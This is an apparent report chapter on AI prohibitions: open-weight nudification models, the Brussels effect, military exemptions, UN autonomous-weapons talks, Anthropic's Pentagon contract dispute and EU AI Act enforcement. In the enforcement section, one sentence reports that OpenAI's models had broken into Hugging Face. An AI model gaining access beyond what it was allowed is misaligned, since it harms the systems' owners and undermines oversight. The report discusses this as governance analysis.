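Unlike a website, which must stay online to serve its users, a model with downloadable weights does not depend on its developer once someone has copied it. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. Anyone with a copy can carry it across a border or use it without an internet connection.

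A developer in a country with no nudification ban might publish the weights of an image generator. Someone in Portugal might then download them, remove the safeguards and share the altered version. An EU authority may be able to make the developer stop offering the original in Europe. That would prevent some later downloads but would not affect the copy in Portugal or any copies made from it.

According to Köver, the EU holds the person who removes the safeguards liable for the altered version. This is fairer than blaming the original developer for everything strangers do. Köver reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that liability for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. But the rule helps only if an authority can identify the person who made the change, who may be anonymous or live outside the EU.

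In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Union suggests that safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse when a provider keeps effective control of a system, for instance through a website. A developer cannot track what people do with copies on their own computers.

Some nudification sites may already use open-weight models. At least two of the ten sites sent users' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label is the only evidence, and a site could have mislabelled its model. If the label is right, closing those two sites would not stop a new site from using the same model.

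A ban can more easily reach hosting platforms, because most people need somewhere to find a model. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited Spaces, small applications that users run on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and found that only 3 percent moderated their own output. Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual images. The article argues that banning apps leaves the underlying models available. Stricter hosts would make those models harder to find, which would matter most to casual users who cannot set one up themselves.

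Developers can also use a licence to exclude users in particular places. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models denied people living in the EU and companies based there the right to use the versions that process images. A law-abiding company in Milan would obey this term, but the licence could not physically stop anyone there from copying the files.

### The dispute over the Brussels effect

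Foreign companies sometimes follow a territory's rules everywhere they operate, even where those rules can't be enforced. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It happens when the EU market is too valuable to leave and running one version of a product costs less than running two.

The EU's data-protection law is the standard example of a law that changed what companies do outside its territory. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent to meet EU standards, and then had little reason to maintain weaker systems elsewhere. The literature review by Schwab and colleagues describes a dispute over whether AI rules will have the same effect.

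Christoph (2026) argues that companies can divide AI compliance by market. A provider can supply the same medical model to hospitals in Lyon and Manila, with EU risk documents for Lyon and a brief disclosure for Manila. Preparing the separate disclosure costs little compared with training the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the models themselves. Even then, Christoph thinks the EU could influence developers only if it specified those requirements early enough.

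Iradukunda (2025) expects the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to have worldwide effects. The code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Since making a different model for each market is expensive, companies that signed the code would use the safer version everywhere.

Both arguments depend on what a company has to change to comply, which varies widely among the safeguards for image generators. A filter that checks users' requests runs outside the model, so a company can switch it on in France and off in the Philippines. Training a model to refuse requests changes the model itself, but this usually happens late and needs much less computation than the main training run, so a company could keep an earlier version for other markets. Removing sexual images from the training data is harder to reverse, because the company would need another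 expensive training run to produce a version trained with them. Iradukunda's argument is therefore more convincing for training data than for filters.

X used both approaches after the outcry over Grok. In January 2026 it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and it applied this restriction to all users. It also said it would block users from generating new pictures of real people in such clothing, but only in places where this was illegal. A company that can identify a user's country can apparently apply one restriction everywhere and a closely related one only in some countries.

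A company that maintains two versions must also test both, keep users from reaching the wrong one, and explain why it permits abroad what it blocks in Europe. Large companies with valuable reputations may prefer one strict rule everywhere. A nudification site has less reputation to lose, and if it already ignores the EU's ban, it has no reason to apply it elsewhere.

A company can also keep its product out of the EU. Meta did this with some of its models through its licence, which protected the company from legal uncertainty but did not spread European standards. A ban has the strongest effect on companies that want European customers and can change their product at moderate cost.

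Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues also discuss, doubts that the political conditions for a Brussels effect still exist. He argues that earlier technology rules could spread while they attracted little political attention, but the US government now treats control over American AI development as a strategic matter. He also thinks EU enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Schwab and colleagues think the published record is not yet enough to answer such doubts. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how companies respond.

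The EU can also influence other legislatures. Kazakhstan's and Peru's lists resemble the EU's in several places, although this does not prove they copied it. If Brazil adopted its own ban on reading employees' emotions, its authorities could inspect the firm in São Paulo directly, which a Spanish regulator cannot do.

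## Military and national-security uses

The EU AI Act's ten bans do not apply to national-security work, even by intelligence services inside the EU. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and lets governments exclude national security. South Korea's Framework Act has a similar exemption. Other rules apply to some military and national-security uses. They include the law of war, human-rights law, internal military orders and, in one American dispute, a supplier's contract.

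### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(3) of the AI Act states that the regulation shall not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". It also excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion depends on purpose, regardless of who sells or uses the system, so a private contractor that runs a targeting system for the Polish army is as exempt as the army itself.

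The AI Act's exclusion for military and national-security uses extends to foreign suppliers. The Act may cover a São Paulo firm that checks a Madrid hotel's calls for angry voices, but it would not cover the same firm if it analysed intercepted calls solely for Spanish military intelligence.

The EU AI Act's exemption covers only systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. According to the recitals, a system sold for both military and police work stays under the Act, and military software comes under it if police borrow the software to monitor a demonstration. An intelligence agency can, however, buy an ordinary police product and use it for national security without the Act applying to that use.

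Defence is fairly easy to recognise, but the border between national security and policing is less clear. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice described national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, for instance against terrorism. Investigating an ordinary crime, even one as serious as murder, is police work. The court added that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. This limits abuse, but somebody has to bring a case first, and people rarely learn that an intelligence service has watched them.

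Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, but may choose to do so. The article includes the understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary policing.

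### The same cameras for police and spies

If police in an EU country want to use live face recognition on a railway station's cameras to find a murder suspect, they must first complete the steps the AI Act sets for live identification, such as getting a judge's authorisation.

A week later the domestic intelligence service uses the same cameras and software to look for a suspected foreign saboteur. The scanning affects travellers in the same way as before, but the AI Act requires none of those steps. Depending on the country, intelligence law may require a warrant from a judge or minister, or only approval from the head of the service.

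The intelligence service is still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia because Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. The court would assess an intelligence service's use of cameras under the same right to privacy, though it usually gives governments more latitude on national security. Its judgment would come years after the surveillance took place.

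Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the purposes for which the AI Act lets police use live recognition, but it is also clearly a matter of national security, which the Act exempts. If police officers operate the cameras for the intelligence service, the government can argue that the purpose is exclusively national security and that no judge has to approve the use. The exemption ends if the officers then keep the system running to catch pickpockets, but an outsider would have trouble proving when the purpose changed.

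### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to every weapon, whether or not it contains AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine, before it adopts a new weapon, whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

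A drone might search a valley for two hours and attack any tank it recognises. The reviewers would have to ask how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and whether rain or camouflage makes that mistake more common. If the drone works in open desert but fails near farms, they could approve it for desert use only.

The protocol does not require a state to publish the review or let an outsider check it. It also does not specify when a software update turns a reviewed weapon into a new one, which matters if the army retrains the drone's recognition model every month. The law of war applies only to armed conflict, so it does not protect the travellers in the railway station.

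### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the defence department. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

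To field a tank-hunting drone, the army would have to test it in realistic conditions, obtain a legal review and win approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

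The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each target. If a commander chooses the valley, the hours and the kind of vehicle to attack, that may count as appropriate human judgement even though a drone picks the individual tank. The directive could in principle allow a weapon that finds and attacks people, if the weapon passed the tests and reviews.

The administration can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September. By late that month the government had not published a new version, Xinhua reported, citing the Washington Post.

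NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. A framework issued under that memorandum had listed AI uses forbidden to national-security agencies, which the EU's exemption does not do. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. The framework depended on the memorandum, which a new president could revoke unilaterally.

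According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the new memorandum also says that AI must not enable "unauthorized surveillance" and makes commanders personally accountable for this, but it leaves open what the government may authorise. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

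### Nuclear launch

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision creates no offence and does not restrict funding. A bill introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

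Both texts concentrate on the launch, but even when a human controls it, a machine's error could cause a launch by misleading that person. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A future officer might have to judge an AI system's warning in a few minutes, without being able to see how the system reached its conclusion.

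On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is a political declaration that does not define control or provide for inspections, and Russia was not part of it. Inspections would be very hard to arrange because a state would have to show a rival the software inside its most secret systems. The statement may still be useful, because neither side gains much from a launch system that could start a war by mistake, and officials in either country who oppose such a system can now cite their president's words.

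### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including a 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

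Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have repeatedly backed efforts to address lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed resolutions by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, with 11 abstentions, and by 166 to 3 in December 2024, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against this one. None of these resolutions is legally binding.

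A group of government experts in Geneva spent three years on a draft that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this structure "a valuable framework".

The first tier contains the bans. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) prohibits using weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. By July 2026 the draft also prohibited using a weapon whose effects the attacker could not anticipate and limit as that law requires. Most of this is already illegal, so the tier would mainly make it harder for a state to claim that existing law does not cover autonomous weapons.

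The second tier sets conditions for weapons that remain lawful. The draft, as quoted by ThePrint in March, required "context appropriate human judgment and control". States would have to test a weapon in realistic and variable conditions and make sure it finds and attacks targets predictably and reliably. The army with the tank-hunting drone could keep it by meeting these conditions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross considered the July text good enough to start treaty negotiations, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two further limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, such as a drone that hunts riflemen, because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, so the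 tank-hunting drone would still be lawful. This would rule out targets such as a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon strikes.

The text became weaker on the last day of the experts' talks in September. According to the Washington Post report that Xinhua relayed, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets selected by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reported the removal of the human-review requirement. The meeting was closed to observers. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

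The experts adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report kept a general requirement of human judgement and control. Austria complained at the meeting of important deletions and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Even the remaining wording may have little practical effect. Turkey stated for the record that the references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

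### The November review conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

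Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports.

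The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, which is the main dispute. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Any single party can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

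The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions because humanitarian law already applies in full, and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from war. That could be true of a drone that identifies tanks more accurately than a frightened gunner. However, the deleted requirement for predictable and reliable operation would have helped show whether a particular weapon had this advantage.

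### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

No statute or treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic tried to set a limit through its contract with the US defence department, awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions.

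The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this.

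The department replied that it had no intention of conducting illegal mass surveillance or of using weapons without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out, because elected officials and the courts, unlike a company's executives, answer to the public for such decisions. The department also feared that in the middle of an operation the software might not perform a task, or the supplier might dispute what the contract meant.

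On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. That left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to work for other agencies.

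Both rulings were preliminary, and neither would have made the two limits binding on the government. Lin accepted that the department was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. It had already reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of the February announcement. That contract permits all lawful purposes, but bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy (chiefly Directive 3000.09) requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract fixed the standards in force at signing, so a later, looser directive would not apply. If so, the contract would be stricter than the loosened directive, but only the two parties could enforce it.

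NSPM-11 then turned the department's position into general policy. The memorandum requires contracts to prohibit suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Suppliers can still decline to sell, but those that do sell will find it harder to keep a veto over how their systems are used.

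Anthropic's argument about surveillance seems to me the stronger of its two, because it concerns a practice that is legal, though many citizens would not expect it to be. The department had the better argument about who should decide. Congress could satisfy both sides by banning the purchase of records for surveillance without a warrant, which would bind every agency and supplier.

### Whether the exemptions are justified

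Governments have serious reasons for keeping defence and intelligence out of general AI laws. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the AI Act had little room to cover it. Listing defence and intelligence systems in a public register would help foreign spies. An army that gives up a weapon may lose to one that keeps it. Officials who inspect civilian systems, such as shop cameras, may also lack the expertise to assess weapons.

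Critics answer that the exemptions leave the gravest risks outside the rules. An employer who reads workers' emotions can ruin careers, but a state can imprison or kill people and classify the evidence. The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes nuclear launch and mass surveillance among its examples of uses to forbid. The exemptions cover nuclear launch entirely and much of mass surveillance.

The reasons given for the exemptions justify some parts better than others. Secrecy is a good argument against a public register, but a judge with security clearance can approve a search in private, and several countries already require this for wiretaps. If a regulator lacks expertise, that is a reason to appoint a different inspector. The EU's limited powers explain the gap in the AI Act, but member states could fill it with national laws.

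Fear of falling behind a rival is a much stronger reason to exempt autonomous weapons than domestic surveillance. A faster weapon might win a battle, but requiring an intelligence service to get a warrant before it scans a railway station does not make a country easier to invade. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act nevertheless exempts military and national-security uses in the same sentence.

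## Who detects and punishes a breach

A large company that breaks one of the EU's bans on AI practices can be fined 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. But somebody first has to notice the breach, and an authority has to prove it. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had appointed both of the main authorities that the AI Act requires.

### From complaint to decision

Suppose an employee of a call centre in Milan suspects that software is using her webcam to track whether she is angry, which the AI Act forbids at work. She can complain to Italy's market-surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act against AI systems. Her trade union could do so too. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. The case would then proceed roughly as follows:

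1. The National Cybersecurity Agency, which Italy has appointed for this task, decides whether to investigate. The act requires it to take complaints into account but does not entitle the employee to a ruling.
2. If it investigates, it can demand the software company's documentation, data sets and source code. It can also monitor the system remotely and inspect the call centre.
3. It tells the companies what it believes they did wrong and lets them respond.
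4. If it finds a breach, it can order the companies to stop, have the software withdrawn from the market and impose a fine.
5. The companies can challenge the decision in the Italian courts.

The employee can also go straight to court, where a judge could order the call centre to stop. But she would have to pay a lawyer, and she has no power to inspect the software herself.

The EU AI Act's original bans took effect in February 2025, its fines in August 2025, and the right to complain to an authority under it only in August 2026.

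### Cases for the AI Office

The European Union's 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. This group has exceptions, including some systems provided by police forces and banks. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as Grok does on X.

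If the company that made the Milan software had also trained the model behind it, the AI Office would supervise that company, while the Italian agency would still supervise the call centre. The agency could ask the AI Office to examine the software company, and the office would have four months to say whether it would act. National authorities would normally remain responsible for a nudification site that runs on another company's open-weight model.

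The AI Office can begin with a simple request for information. The company does not have to answer, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. A formal decision requires the company to reply. Inspectors can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the inspectors, national authorities can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary.

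Before the AI Office establishes a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding and close the case. This may end a harmful practice sooner than years of litigation would, but it lets a company that broke a ban avoid a fine by promising to change. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave the office false information.

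Without a settlement, the AI Office can order the company to comply, fine it, and charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €2 billion takes in about €5.5 million a day, so it would owe up to about €274,000 for each day it failed to comply.

The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties.

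The amendment requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to be set in the budget. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That unit works mainly on the duties for powerful models, so the figure does not show how many people are available to enforce the bans.

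### Which countries have an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market-surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that test and certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the AI Act, counted the appointments on 17 June 2026:

- Nine states had appointed both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
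- Twelve had appointed only one, or had announced or proposed their choices.
- Six had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

The count is only a rough guide to where authorities can enforce the bans, because it also depends on notifying authorities, which play no part in enforcement. Spain, for example, founded an AI supervisory agency in 2023 and has designated it for market surveillance, but the institute places Spain in the middle group because the country has only proposed a notifying authority.

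The institute counts Denmark as complete because a law in force since August 2025 names its authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (6 August 2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. One possible explanation is that the authorities existed in law before they were ready to take complaints.

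If the employee had worked in Vienna, she would have had no market-surveillance authority to complain to in June. She could still have sued, or complained to the data-protection authority under data-protection law. Every member state has also named bodies to protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen, but under the amended act they obtain AI documentation through the market-surveillance authority. Their power to obtain it is therefore of little use where no such authority exists. The Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice for failing to appoint one.

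### How large a fine can be

A company that breaks one of the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 99*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €140 million.

For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies instead, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The EU generally puts a company in this class if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An independent nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, less than half the maximum a Texas court can impose for a single violation.

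The 2026 amendment extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large for this class, but they still face the higher figure if they break a ban.

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine for breaking a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small website | €1 million | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Medium-sized company | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
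| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |

The small mid-cap in the table has twice the turnover of the medium-sized company but faces ten times the maximum fine. The lower maximum makes sense for a start-up that misjudged an unclear condition, since a €35 million fine would bankrupt it, but less sense for a site whose whole business is illegal. An order to withdraw the system would hurt such a site more than the fine, if an authority could enforce the order.

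These are maximums, and authorities must take into account how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional. Each member state also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so police who broke the ban on live facial recognition might face no fine.

### Enforcement since February 2025

On 2 December 2026, the day the nudification ban began to apply, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of contributing to gender-based violence and how they were stopping users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

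The Commission made these requests for information under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The choice makes practical sense because an app store that offers somebody else's nudification app does not obviously break the AI Act's ban, while the Digital Services Act requires very large services to reduce the risks they create. Such a request is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

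The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Those questions concern how the companies' systems behaved, so they don't show that anyone is enforcing the list of banned practices. The same newsletter reports that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

The Commission's announcement of 2 December mentions the maximum fines but cites no case of an authority imposing a fine under Article 5. This is weak evidence that no authority had done so, because national authorities handle many of the cases and report their fines to the Commission only once a year.

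Regulators have already used older laws to punish similar conduct. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €700,000, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition would not cover the analysis of customers' emotions.

### The dispute over Budapest Pride

Hungary was an early test of the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament changed the law so that police could prohibit Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Civil-rights groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that this violated the Act and called on the European Commission to respond.

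Attending a prohibited march is not one of the serious offences for which the AI Act allows live identification. But searching recorded footage several days later would not break the ban, so the dispute was largely about whether the Hungarian system worked in real time. Police send pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with a database of faces. The groups argued that the institute could do this quickly enough to identify people during a march.

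More than 100,000 people joined the Budapest march on 28 June 2025, and the police later announced that they would not fine the participants. That decision removed the most obvious test case, a court challenge by someone fined because of a face match. The AI Act's own penalties did not take effect until five weeks after the march.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Hungary has since appointed the minister for enterprise development as a market-surveillance authority. The AI Act requires such authorities to be independent and impartial, but a minister who received a complaint about police use of facial recognition would have to judge another part of the same government. The AI Office could not take over, because its exclusive powers cover companies that provide certain AI systems, not police forces that use them. The Commission could bring Hungary before the Court of Justice for breaching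 EU law, but that usually takes years.

### Who is supposed to notice

An authority cannot punish a breach that nobody reports or discovers. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 127 prohibitions and found that 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach.

Of the prohibitions that address detection, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and another 30 percent do not specify who must monitor. Only 14 percent name an outside monitor, which is about eight of all 127 prohibitions. These monitors include the police in Taiwan, a ministry that buys AI systems in Japan, and the official in charge of an election in Singapore.

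The EU does better than most jurisdictions because the majority of its prohibitions name some way to detect a breach. But the survey found no prohibition that gives the AI Office a duty to monitor compliance. The office may investigate a company only if it has reason to suspect a breach.

Yicai reports that the AI Office has set up separate online channels for public complaints, companies that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers. It also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

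Absolute bans have the weakest arrangements for detecting breaches. Of the 39, 27 name no detection mechanism, partly because many are in criminal statutes and ethics charters. Conditional bans also produce records that absolute bans do not. If police may use live facial recognition only with a judge's approval, each lawful use leaves an application, a decision and a notification, which an inspector can compare with the system's logs. Under an absolute ban, an employer who secretly uses software to read workers' emotions has no reason to register it.

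Ordinary criminal law often works despite the same weakness. A burglary statute does not name anyone to look for burglars, but the victim comes home to a broken window and calls the police. Relying on victims works less well for many AI bans. The employee in Milan may never learn that software analysed her face, and a customer whose insurer charged more because of an illegal social score would see only the price. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows that something is wrong but usually cannot tell which tool produced it.

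A legislature could keep a ban absolute and still provide for detection. It could require employers to disclose all software that analyses video of their staff, or pay an inspectorate to make unannounced visits. For capability bans, it could require outside testing before release. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. Schwab and colleagues report that testers complain of inconsistent access and of having days rather than weeks to do the work. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the survey with a public body that evaluates AI, only the EU has given that body power to act on its findings.

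### Whether bans work without enforcement

Supporters of the bans can reply that a law may work even if authorities seldom punish anyone. A company's lawyers may reject a product because it is illegal, and its customers may refuse to buy it. Such successes are hard to see because a product that nobody launches leaves no record.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the company with a turnover of €2 billion could earn €5 million from an illegal product. Weighing only that profit against the maximum fine of €140 million, it would go ahead only if it put the chance of being fined below about 3.6 percent (5 divided by 140). It would also fear bad publicity and an order to withdraw the product, so an even lower chance might deter it.

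A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million and a profit of €400,000 would still have €330,000 left after paying the maximum fine. The fine alone would not deter such a site, even if it were certain to be imposed.

Some companies have withdrawn or changed products of the kind the EU bans, but it is hard to attribute these decisions to the bans. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire a tool that inferred emotions from faces, before the EU had agreed to ban any use of this technology. X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, eleven months before the nudification ban applied. Public anger and older laws gave X enough reason to act, although the prospect of new legislation may have contributed.

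The evidence from nudification sites is less encouraging. Nine of the ten most visited were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began, even though its start date had been public since July, so the threat alone had not made them leave.

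## What a binding global agreement would add

The operators of a nudification site can avoid the EU's fines by running it from a country that doesn't ban such sites. If nearly every country joined a treaty banning them, the operators would have few places left to run one. No AI treaty does this, and the Council of Europe's AI convention contains no bans and is not yet in force. Four older treaties, on chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, show what a global agreement can achieve and how it can fail.

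### Four treaties and their record

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 parties in 2025. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties. The treaty counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that suits that purpose. For example, a waterworks may store chlorine, but an army may not put it in shells. The definition also covers poisons invented after it was written.

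Inspectors from the convention's organisation in The Hague visit military sites and private chemical plants. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention failed in Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared. But in 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none had done so by 2025.

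The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had 189 parties in 2025. Its ban is just as broad, but it has no inspectors. Negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention's main success is that no government openly claims to have biological weapons, so one that wants them has to work in secret. The Soviet Union ratified the convention and then expanded a hidden programme with tens of thousands of staff. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

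The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their records of nuclear material using its own measurements, seals and cameras. The treaty had 191 parties in 2025, counting North Korea, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

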